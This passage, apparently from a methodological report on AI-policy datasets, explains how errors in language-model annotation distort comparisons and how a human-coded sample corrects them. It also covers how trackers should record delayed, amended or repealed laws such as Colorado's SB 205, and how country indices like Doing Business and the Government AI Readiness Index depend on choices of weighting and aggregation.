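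### Laws that the team cannot read

Models are most useful, and their output is hardest to check, when the researchers don't know the language. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* used models to help extract provisions from much of its collection, with checks on their output. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough to work in it, so the researchers used AI-assisted translation for those laws and checked it with a "round trip", comparing the original with a version translated into English and back again. Experts resolved any divergences. The dataset stores each provision word for word in both the original language and English, so a Korean lawyer, for example, can check the translation behind a code.

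Every record that a model helped to make has a confidence flag, and two researchers must validate a low-confidence record before the team accepts it. When the study was published, no record was still flagged as low-confidence. Either the researchers had cleared all the doubtful records or few had ever been flagged, and users would need to know how many were ever flagged to tell which.

Translating a text back into its original language can't reveal errors that the second translation reverses. In the German text of the EU's AI Act, *Betreiber* means a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. A translator could easily write "operator", which in the English text is a broader term that also covers developers and importers. Translated back, "operator" becomes *Betreiber* again, so the check passes although the English version now seems to bind far more companies. The team had outside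 experts review its findings for each jurisdiction. They could catch a mistake like this, but someone reviewing a whole country's findings may not notice one word.

Two of the team's coding rules would also help the MIT project. To code a risk, researchers had to point to a specific passage about it, and could not infer it from the sector that a law covers. Under this rule, a general reference to risk management would not count as coverage of governance failure. Researchers also recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing a prescribed search, and otherwise marked the coverage as uncertain.

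### How an accurate model produces a false difference

Suppose a tracker holds 500 guidance documents and 500 statutes, and 20% of each group addresses fraud. A model correctly tags all 200 of these documents, but it also wrongly tags 75 other guidance documents because they are full of words like "oversight" and "accountability". The tracker will show that 35% of the guidance addresses fraud but only 20% of the statutes do, and an analyst may conclude that legislators are neglecting fraud.

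The model was right about 92.5% of the documents. A standard significance test would not expose the mistake, because a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million if the two groups had equal shares. Adding more documents of the same kinds would make the false difference look more certain. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even 95% accuracy gives no protection when the errors are related to whatever the researcher is comparing.

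In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation to show how badly accuracy can mislead. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the chance of a bad reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 on their statistical model's scale. Three simulated coders then labelled the records.

| Errors the coder makes | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
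| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder produced the estimate closest to the true difference between the groups. Random errors shrink the estimated difference towards zero, so a researcher who knows the errors are random can treat the result as a minimum. Errors concentrated in one group can make the estimate too large or too small.

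Yang and Wang also used eight models to recode the data behind two published studies. In a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American pupils, human graders' scores for social studies essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) produced a modest effect, and one with a correlation of 0.65 produced the largest.

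The second study found that Russian state television mentioned Russian officials more in good economic news than in bad. Two of the eight models reversed this result. The original labels came from crowd workers, who may have been wrong about some of the broadcasts. But two models that labeled half of the news items differently also gave estimates with opposite signs, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

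Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, each given several versions of the instructions, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts in group A have this label more often than texts in group B", once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

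The overall error rate is the average of two rates: how often the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, and how often they hid or reversed one that the human labels did show. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, these were 26% and 36%, for an average of 31%. The smallest models averaged 50%, barely better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. High agreement with the human labels made errors less likely but did not rule them out. In one task, a model scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false labels, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

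These rates overstate the danger somewhat. A result that is barely significant with one set of labels and just misses significance with another counts as an error, even if the two estimates are nearly the same. Baumann and colleagues found the most errors near the significance threshold, though errors also occurred far from it. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o and should make fewer mistakes, although the gains from larger models were shrinking in the study. The risk of error was unrelated to how well human coders agreed on a task, so high reliability among a tracker's human coders does not justify having a model do the coding.

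A researcher who wants a particular answer can search for a model and instructions that produce it. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one tested combination of model and instructions would have produced one. Camuffo and colleagues found that changes in wording, context or model moved the results of typical business research tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points. A tracker that uses a model should therefore publish the model version, the instructions and every combination it tried. It should also rerun its main comparisons with two or three other models and report whether the results hold.

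### Correcting the count with a human sample

Rerunning the analysis shows whether the choice of model matters, but not which model is right. For that, people have to read some of the documents. Suppose a model tags 300 of 1,000 documents as covering a risk. Experts then code a random 100 of the 1,000 without seeing the model's answers, with these results:

| | Experts: covers the risk | Experts: does not |
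|---|---|---|
| Model tagged it | 20 | 10 |
| Model did not tag it | 7 | 63 |

In the sample, the model missed 7 documents and wrongly tagged 10, so its count was 3 too high. Subtracting the same net error from the full collection gives the corrected share:

0.30 + (7 − 10)/100 = 0.27

Each document in the sample stands for ten in the collection, so the 7 misses represent 70 documents and the 10 false tags represent 100. The corrected count is 300 + 70 − 100 = 270.

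This is the simplest case of *design-based supervised learning*, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The full method also works for regressions, and it trains a second model to predict the experts' codes from the first model's labels and other information about each document. The first model's errors can follow any pattern, as long as the researcher knows each document's chance of entering the expert sample and no document has a chance of zero. The MIT team's spot-checks of its Map don't meet this condition, because someone picked the documents for looking wrong. The team can use the checks to improve its instructions, but not to estimate how often the model errs overall.

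The experts' sample alone would also give 27%, since they found the risk in 27 of 100 documents. The model's labels help by narrowing the margin of error, and more accurate labels narrow it more. The 95% margin is about 8.3 percentage points either way for the sample alone and 7.7 points for the corrected estimate. The improvement is small because the model mislabeled 17 of the 100 documents. If it had mislabeled only four, two in each direction, the margin would have been about 3.7 points.

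Researchers who compare groups have to correct the model's errors separately for each group. In the fraud example, the model overstated the share by 15 points for guidance and by nothing for statutes, an average of 7.5 points. Subtracting 7.5 from both would give 27.5% and 12.5%, which keeps the false gap of 15 points. Correcting each group with its own 100 expert-coded documents would bring both estimates close to 20%. This is practical for two groups but not for 50 states, where experts would have to code 5,000 documents.

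Baumann and colleagues tested the method and found that it greatly reduced false differences. But it also missed more real ones, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without a correction. This loss comes mostly from reporting uncertainty accurately, since the uncorrected mixture detects more differences partly by understating uncertainty. They also found that conclusions drawn from 1,000 human labels alone were wrong about 20% of the time, a lower error rate than that of any method that used model labels. A tracker of AGORA's size, which people already code in full, therefore gains little from a model except speed and extra codes. The gain is larger for a collection of many thousands of state bills that nobody has time to read.

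The correction treats the experts' codes as the truth, so if a stricter expert had found the risk in 22 of the 100 documents instead of 27, the corrected share would have been 22%. Experts' codes for legal texts usually contain errors, as AGORA's reliability test showed, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models for concepts whose meaning experts dispute, because there is no agreed answer to correct towards.

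The method also corrects totals but not individual records. In the example, about 100 of the model's 300 tags are wrong and about 70 relevant documents have no tag. An analyst can trust the 27% within its margin of error, but a lawyer who downloads the list of tagged laws will still find that about a third are irrelevant.

A simple random sample can miss rare codes. If 1% of documents address AI welfare, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Researchers can instead have experts read every document the model tagged and a random sample of the rest. They can still estimate the total because they know each document's chance of selection. Suppose the model tags 20 of 1,000 documents and the experts confirm 12. If the experts then read 98 of the other 980 and find one more, that document represents ten, so the estimate rises from 12 to 22. If they find none, the estimate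 stays at 12, so the result depends on whether one document is in the sample.

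## What happens to the data when laws are delayed, amended or repealed?

The code a dataset assigns to a law can be correct at first and wrong a year later, because lawmakers keep postponing, amending and repealing laws after passing them, sometimes before their duties begin. A law also has separate dates for its proposal, passage, signing, the start of its duties and the start of enforcement.

AGORA's main status field has three values: "Proposed", "Enacted" and "Defunct". Each row records only the dates of the proposal and the latest status, so when the status changes, the new status date replaces the old one. AGORA's documentation doesn't define "Defunct", so the label may cover both bills that died in committee and repealed laws.

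### A Colorado law that never started

Colorado's SB 205 of 2024 was one of the first broad state laws on AI. It required organisations that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring, to take steps against discrimination.

| Date | Event | Start date for companies' duties |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor signs SB 205 | 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Governor signs SB 25B-004, which delays SB 205 | 30 June 2026 |
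| 27 April 2026 | Federal court temporarily blocks enforcement of SB 205 | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Governor signs SB 26-189, which replaces SB 205 | 1 January 2027, under the new act |

The dates of the first signing and the delay come from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler and Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *SB 25B-004* (2025). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports the court order. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), confirms that SB 205 will never take effect.

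By AGORA's definitions, the correct status for SB 205 was "Enacted" for two years, though no company had a duty under it during that time. The delay changed neither the status nor its date. Once staff mark the law "Defunct", the row will keep the dates of its proposal and repeal but lose the date of its enactment, May 2024. An analyst who then counts the laws enacted in 2024 will get one fewer than someone who counted them a year earlier.

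By early December 2026 Colorado had enacted three acts on this subject, but none had yet required any company to do anything. A tracker that counts enactments could count all three, including one that only postponed a date. That act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), has the misleading title "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but its text only changes 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Act concerning measures to increase transparency for Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) mentions the delay in its description but files the act under the instrument "user/subject right". Anyone who counts new user rights by filtering that column will include a postponement.

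The 2026 act also makes it unclear what one row should represent. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* says that lawmakers "repeal and reenact, with amendments" the relevant part of the state's code. A coder could reasonably record this as one law with new text, or as one repealed law and one new law. The choice matters less if the tracker publishes both the number of acts passed since 2024 (three), which measures legislative activity, and the number of AI laws of this kind now on the books (one), which measures what companies have to follow.

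Copying a law's official "effective date" into a dataset can introduce errors, because the duties it creates may start later. The Colorado General Assembly's page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists 14 May 2026 as the new act's effective date, but the summary on the same page gives 1 January 2027 as the start of developers' duties. A program that read only the date field would record those duties as starting seven and a half months early.

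Enforcement may come later still. In October 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules that kept the January date, and promised in an accompanying letter to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise doesn't bind the office and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. Until 2030, the act also requires the attorney general to give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking action. A dataset therefore needs a separate date for the first enforcement action, though that date doesn't show whether companies comply.

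Out-of-date statuses can spread quickly. Tech Times published *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) on 8 June, 25 days after the law's repeal. In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which had already been repealed.

Some laws expire without any new act. Utah's AI Policy Act has a built-in repeal date, which lawmakers moved to 1 July 2027 in a 2025 act that MultiState counts among that year's new laws. If they don't extend it again, the law will lapse with no new document to alert a tracker's staff, and the tracker will probably still list it as "Enacted". A column for expiry dates would prevent this.

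### One European act, many start dates

EU law distinguishes an act's entry into force, when it becomes part of the law, from its application, when people have to follow it. The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set its rules to apply in four stages between February 2025 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then changed the timetable. The law firm Garrigues notes that this amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules for "high-risk" systems would have started to apply.

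| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices; staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Same |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Transparency of AI-generated content, for some existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
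| New ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material | None | 2 December 2026 |

A row that lists the EU AI Act as "in force since August 2024" is correct in EU usage, but the Act's duties for hiring software apply 40 months later. Digital Policy Alert instead uses "in force" for the day in 2027 when the duties in Colorado's new act begin. An analyst who merges two trackers' "in force" columns without checking may be mixing dates of entry into force with dates of application.

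Even specialists can make mistakes when they give one date for several rules. The introduction to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for both groups of high-risk rules, but a later passage correctly gives 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A dataset with a separate row for each group would make this mistake less likely and easier to spot.

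Amendments can also make a code wrong without changing any dates. The AI literacy rule originally required companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires measures that "support the development" of literacy, and companies needn't guarantee any particular level. A coder who labelled this a binding training requirement in 2025 should review that label.

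The 27 member states share these dates but are not equally ready to enforce the act. Each had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the official list about a year later, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given full notice of the central contact point the act requires, and Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had given provisional notice. A researcher who gives all 27 countries the same start date for enforcement will be wrong about most of them.

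### Promises that companies withdraw

A company can rewrite its safety policy at any time, without a vote or an official journal to record the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

AGORA's three statuses can't record this change, because Anthropic still has a safety policy. If staff replace the archived text with the new version, the table loses the old promise, but if they keep the old text, it still lists a promise Anthropic has withdrawn. Each version needs its own row, with its start and end dates. This will matter more as AGORA adds major corporate commitments, which the Emerging Technology Observatory lists among its next priorities.

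A dataset that keeps only the latest version of each company's commitments can't be used to study whether voluntary promises last. Suppose ten companies promise to pause under certain conditions and four later withdraw the promise. The dataset would show six companies with the promise and no withdrawals, as if every company that made the promise had kept it in place.

### A fall from 40 laws to 11

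A change in how a dataset counts laws can look like a change in lawmaking. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 30 AI laws passed in 2023 and 40 in 2024, based on a search of legislation from 114 countries for the term "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) switched to data from Digital Policy Alert, covered only countries in the G20 group of large economies, and counted 11 laws for 2025. Adding the 2025 figure to the earlier series would make AI lawmaking appear to fall by almost three quarters.

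Most of the fall comes from leaving out countries outside the G20. The 2025 edition names the 15 places with the most AI laws in 2024, which together account for 36 of the 40. Eight of them are G20 countries, with 19 laws between them. Some or all of the other four laws may also have come from G20 countries, so the G20 total was between 19 and 23. Dropping the other countries therefore explains 17 to 21 of the 29 missing laws. The remaining 8 to 12 could reflect the new search method, a real decline or both.

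The method affected the running totals, since a total of laws passed can't shrink when a year is added. The 2025 edition reports that the United States passed 27 AI laws from 2016 to 2024, but the 2026 edition reports 25 from 2016 to 2025. Russia's total fell from 20 to 5. Japan's rose from 4 to 10, which is more than one added year is likely to explain.

Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the methodology has changed, and it recalculated every year since 2016 for its new chart, so the trend line within the 2026 edition is usable for the G20. The previous edition also had a break, because the team had lost access to some countries' legislative databases. Republished figures often omit such footnote warnings. Our World in Data republishes the count under nearly identical titles, *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) and *Cumulative AI-related bills passed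 into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), but the notes beneath the charts describe different countries and search methods. A reader who added the new figures to the earlier ones would have to compare those notes to find the break.

To join two series that count laws differently, researchers need at least one year counted both ways for the same countries. If the old method found 20 G20 laws in 2024 and the new one found 10, they would know that the old figures are about twice as high as the new ones.

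### Years in which some legislatures don't meet

Brennen counted 109 state AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 a year earlier. There is no known change in method, but the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even years. Their absence may account for the whole fall in the number of laws, though it can't account for all ten states that dropped out of the count.

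Stanford HAI counts 12 AI laws in Texas for 2025, all or nearly all of them presumably from the regular session, which ended in early June. MultiState lists two more from Nevada, and Montana enacted its Right to Compute Act that April. Subtracting these 15 from the 121 leaves 106 for the first half of 2025. If the four states enacted nothing in the first half of 2026, the comparable figure is 109, a slight rise. The estimate is rough because Stanford HAI and Brennen don't count exactly the same laws, but not subtracting North Dakota's 2025 laws makes it conservative. Federal pressure may still have deterred some of the six other states, or steered lawmakers towards subjects the White House tolerates, as Brennen also suggests, but the drop of 12 laws is not evidence of either.

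The first half of 2024 would have been a better baseline, because the same four legislatures had no regular session that year. Researchers can also compare two-year periods, since each includes a regular session in every state.

A cruder mistake is to compare part of one year with the whole of another. Brennen's group counted 159 AI laws for all of 2025, and 38 of them, nearly a quarter, came after 1 July. Comparing a part-year count of 109 with that total would suggest a fall of 31%. Year labels need checking too. MultiState's 2025 list includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because it groups laws by legislative session rather than signing date.

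### Recent years look thin

Because staff add many documents late, trackers also undercount recent years. Suppose governments adopt 100 AI policies each year, and a tracker lists 50 of them by the end of that year, 80 a year later and all 100 a year after that. At the end of 2026 it will show 100 policies for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 50 for 2026, as if policymaking had halved in two years.

A fair comparison takes each year's count after the same delay. The tracker had 50 policies for 2025 at the end of 2025 and 50 for 2026 at the end of 2026, so these counts show no change. A researcher can also divide each count by the share of a year's policies that the tracker has usually recorded by that point, which gives 80/0.8 = 100 for 2025 and 50/0.5 = 100 for 2026. Both methods need old copies of the dataset, and both fail if staff start recording policies faster. AGORA's recent expansion to four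 universities may well speed up its recording.

The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes AGORA on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Version 1.30.0 comes with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Two researchers whose files have the same checksum almost certainly have the same data. But the documentation asks users only to cite the dataset by name and link. If a study does only this, readers cannot tell whether a different result comes from an error or from a later release. Studies should give the version number, its date and any filters, such as the exclusion of records that nobody has validated.

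Researchers can also use old versions to recover some of the dates that AGORA overwrites, since an earlier release will still have SB 205's enactment date if the law was in it. But a row may change between two releases because of a new law or a correction, and the files alone don't always show which.

### One row for each change

Datasets of conflicts and protests usually have one row for each dated event, and the same form suits laws. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) comes close to this. It lists the new Colorado act as under deliberation on 1 May 2026, adopted on 12 May when the legislature passed it, adopted again on 14 May when the governor signed it, and in force on 1 January 2027.

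Event rows are easy to miscount. This act has two "adopted" steps, and Digital Policy Alert has a second record of it, with its own timeline, for a different policy instrument. Each row therefore needs an identifier for the law, so that users can count laws as well as events. Each row also needs to show whether its event has happened or is only scheduled. SB 205 had two scheduled start dates, and a dataset that recorded either as fact would now contain an event that never happened.

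A usable row would give the law's identifier, the provision concerned, the type of event, its date, whether it is scheduled or has happened, the source, and the date staff recorded it. Users could then reconstruct what the law required on any past day. For example, the rows for SB 205 would show that on 1 March 2026 it was a signed law whose duties were due to start on 30 June. The gap between the event date and the recording date also shows how long staff usually take to add an event, so users can estimate how many recent events are missing.

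This is more work than updating one status field, and a small team could not do it for the more than 1,000 AI bills that states now consider each year. The team could start with the 26 laws on MultiState's November 2025 list that put duties on private companies, and check their dates every few months.

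## Can policies be added up into a country score?

An *index* is one score made by combining several codes. To build one, researchers choose indicators, put them on a common scale, give each a weight and pick a rule for combining them. Countries are easier to compare by a single score than by long lists of laws, but each step requires a judgement that can change which country comes first.

### From codes to a score

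For example, the AI and Democratic Values Index, from the US research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, scores each country on 12 questions. A country gets one point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and none for "no" (Puerta Pereira, 2025, *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*). Every question has the same weight, which is not neutral here, because a country earns as much for endorsing the OECD's AI principles as for giving people a legal right to algorithmic transparency.

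Most indices mix different units, such as the number of laws and the share of the population online, so their makers rescale them. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1, and places the others in proportion. Suppose three countries have 2, 6 and 12 binding AI rules. The middle one scores (6 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.4. If the top country then repeals two rules, the middle one scores (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, although its own rules haven't changed. Researchers can avoid this by fixing both ends of the scale in advance, but then they have to decide how many rules should score 1.

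The last step, combining the indicators, can matter most. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on its rules for AI and 0.1 on enforcing them, while country B scores 0.5 on both. The two countries tie at 0.5 if the indicators are combined with an arithmetic mean, but a geometric mean gives A 0.3 and B 0.5.

| Combining rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% rules, 40% enforcement | 0.58 | 0.50 |
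| Geometric mean (the square root of rules × enforcement) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The same four scores can produce a tie, put A ahead or put B ahead, depending on how they are combined. In an average, good rules can make up for missing enforcement. An average therefore suits a claim about how much of the work of governing AI a country has done, but not the claim that it governs AI well, because a rule that nobody enforces protects few people and an enforcer without rules has little to enforce. The geometric mean fits the second claim better, since a low score on either rules or enforcement pulls the total down sharply.

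Munck and Verkuilen, who criticized the definitions used in democracy datasets, also argued that the rule for combining scores has to follow from a theory of how the parts of a concept relate. If democracy requires both contested elections and a broad right to vote, adding the two scores is a mistake, because a country where only men can vote would count as partly democratic just for holding contested elections.

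V-Dem's electoral democracy index is a compromise that averages the weighted mean of its components with their product. The same formula gives A (0.50 + 0.09)/2 = 0.295 and B (0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. B still scores higher, but A gets some credit for its rules. This method also assumes a theory of how the parts relate, in which they can partly replace one another.

### Two rankings of countries

Two current indices try to score nearly every country on AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, makes the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the British consultancy Oxford Insights makes the Government AI Readiness Index.

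| | Global Index on Responsible AI | Government AI Readiness Index |
|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | Second, July 2026 | 2025, corrected in January 2026 |
| Countries | 135 | 195 |
| Subject | Whether countries govern AI in a way that respects human rights | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public |
| Parts | Three pillars: AI policy, civil society engagement, enabling conditions | 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars |
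| Main sources | One local expert per country | Published statistics and policy documents |
| Weights | A set weight for each pillar (first edition) | Equal in 2024, apparently unequal in 2025 |
| Top country | Norway | United States |

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring of the index's first edition. A researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions, 98 on each of 19 subjects. A central team reviewed the answers and turned them into scores from 0 to 100 for government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. It then adjusted these scores with a coefficient based on World Bank and Freedom House ratings of factors such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression.

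The coefficient stands in for how well each country's AI policies work, which the team didn't measure. If it multiplies the score, two countries that both earn 60 for their frameworks, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.6, end up with 54 and 36. This is a sensible guess about enforcement, but it is based on the whole state rather than its AI rules. Researchers who use the index to test whether free countries govern AI more responsibly will find that they do, partly because the score already includes ratings of freedom.

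The index's second edition distinguishes more clearly between having a policy and carrying it out. Its researchers looked for evidence such as budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring, according to the launch announcement carried in African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026). Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* repeats the makers' claim that the index measures whether policies work. That claim goes too far, since a budget is evidence that a government acted but does not show whether anyone benefited.

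With one expert per country, the makers also can't easily tell whether a low score comes from a strict expert or a weak country. Having all 135 experts rate the same few vignettes, like those V-Dem uses, would help.

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) warn that the scores and ranks Oxford Insights published in December 2025, in the latest edition of its Government AI Readiness Index, were incorrect. The press had already used them. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported that the Philippines had risen to 49th and that China was 6th, but the corrected ranks are 43rd and 8th. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* reports that Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised a climb of 16 places to 60th. Its corrected rank is 58th. The 2023 edition also needed a second version, with what Hankins, Fuentes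 Nettel and colleagues (2023) call minor corrections in *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*.

Even correct ranks are hard to compare from one year to the next. Up to 2024, Oxford Insights asked how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and averaged 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. In 2025 it changed the question and the indicators, and China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, and think that a complete picture would place it higher still. The new framework could also explain part of the rise. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) had ranked China 20th, largely because of missing data. According to *Data Critique*, a University of California, Los Angeles project page on the 2024 edition, Oxford Insights filled such gaps with the average of other countries in the same region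 and income group. This keeps a secretive government from scoring zero, but the substituted figure doesn't measure that government's own readiness.

The weights seem to have changed too. A plain average of the six published pillar scores would put Denmark 5th and China 12th, but the index ranks them 11th and 8th. China outscores Denmark on only two pillars, AI infrastructure and the development and spread of AI, so the index must give those two more weight relative to the others than a plain average would. That is reasonable for an index of readiness, but neither pillar is about governing AI. The governance pillar, where Denmark scores 94 and China 91, is more relevant to how well a country regulates.

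A geometric mean would be a poor choice for this index because the 18 countries that score 0 on policy capacity would all score 0 overall. Bolivia, which scores 43.5 on governance, would tie with North Korea, which scores 11.6.

The two indices disagree most about countries in the middle. Kyrgyzstan scores 51.64 on the Global Index, the second-highest score in Asia and ahead of Singapore (45.21) and China (43.58). Oxford Insights ranks Singapore 7th and Kyrgyzstan 119th. The gap remains on Oxford Insights' governance pillar alone, where Singapore scores 78 and Kyrgyzstan 31. The indices cover different periods, and a single expert's standards may have raised or lowered any of the three Global Index scores. But the indices also define good governance differently. Anyone who quotes either rank as a measure of "AI governance" is choosing one of those definitions, probably without having read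 either.

The simplest country measure is whether a government has published a national AI strategy. Stanford HAI maps these strategies in its 2026 AI Index, partly with data from Oxford Insights, and cautions that the results show "policy intent rather than actual progress". The caution also applies to any index that gives points for strategies.

### Many policies or strict ones

Environmental policy researchers separate *density*, the number of policies a government has, from *intensity*, how strict or ambitious they are. Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015), in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, scored the intensity of each climate policy instrument in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom, using features such as its objectives, scope, budget and monitoring. They could then compare the combined intensity of each country's policies as well as their number.

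Suppose country X has ten voluntary AI guidelines, each with an intensity of 0.1, and country Y has two binding laws, each with an intensity of 0.8. X has five times Y's density, but Y has eight times X's average intensity and a higher total, 1.6 against 1.0. Both the average and the total can mislead when used alone. If Y adds a guideline with an intensity of 0.2, its average falls from 0.8 to 0.6 although it now does slightly more. Governments can raise their totals by adding weak documents, and X would overtake Y with seven more guidelines of the same intensity. An index should therefore publish density and average intensity separately.

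In the second edition of the Global Index, the size of the AI policy gap between the Global North and South depends on whether non-binding policies count. The average country had policies on 11.1 of the index's topics in the North and 4.7 in the South, a ratio of about 2.4. But 78% of the cases in the South were non-binding, against 42% in the North. If those shares apply to the average country, it has binding rules on about 6.4 topics in the North and about one in the South, a ratio of more than six.

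A policy's intensity depends on more than whether it is binding. A binding duty to publish an annual report may cost a company less than a voluntary standard that its biggest customers insist on. Coders would need to record at least who has to comply, what they have to do and what happens if they don't. AGORA's yes-or-no codes for enforcement cover only some of this.

### How a ranking changed what it measured

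The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the best-documented case of a country index that governments took seriously. From 2003 it measured how easily a small or medium-sized local firm could operate under a country's rules. Lawyers, accountants and other experts estimated, for example, the time and cost of registering a company or getting a building permit. The final editions ranked 190 economies by the simple average of their scores on ten topics.

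Verdict, a business news site, reports that David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin all based national targets on the ranking, and that the Bank made some of its loans conditional on a better rank. In 2012 Putin ordered that Russia, then 120th, reach 20th place by 2018. It was 28th in the last edition. Stevenson, in *Out of Business*, objects that countries rose by adopting standard free-market reforms, which rarely made them richer. The index was built on a theory of good regulation, and a country could move up by dropping a useful safeguard.

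The World Bank's Doing Business scores depended more on rules than on practice. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, found almost no relationship between the official times and those firms reported in surveys. Firms in the same country reported very different waits for the same permit, because many got it through a deal with officials. A government could therefore climb the ranking by shortening the official procedure while many firms waited as long as before.

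In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report because of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, and it later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China had been about to fall from 78th to 85th place. The changes raised its score by less than one point out of 100, but that kept it in 78th place because many countries had nearly equal scores.

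The investigators also found that the office of the Bank's president had pressed staff to change the method itself to help China, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's former chief executive and by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role, and the Fund's board kept her in office after a review. On 16 September 2021 the Bank released the investigation and ended the *Doing Business* report.

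Its successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in 2024 with 50 economies. The Bank now scores three things separately: the regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. For the third, it relies heavily on surveys of firms, which expert estimates can't replace. It publishes scores for each pillar and topic but no overall ranking, so a president has no single number to set as a target. In the first edition, economies scored higher on their regulations than on the services needed to follow them, a gap that a combined score would have hidden.

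Governments can raise their scores on AI indices more easily than they could on Doing Business, because a ministry can write a national strategy in a few months without changing any official procedure. Oxford Insights invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition of its index. This will fill gaps in the data, but it will most help governments that employ people to prepare submissions. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) notes that countries with public data on their AI governance score markedly higher on another ranking, the AGILE Index, and treats transparency as a driver of progress. Transparency may drive progress, but coders also find more to give points for in countries that publish more.

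### The case for scoring countries

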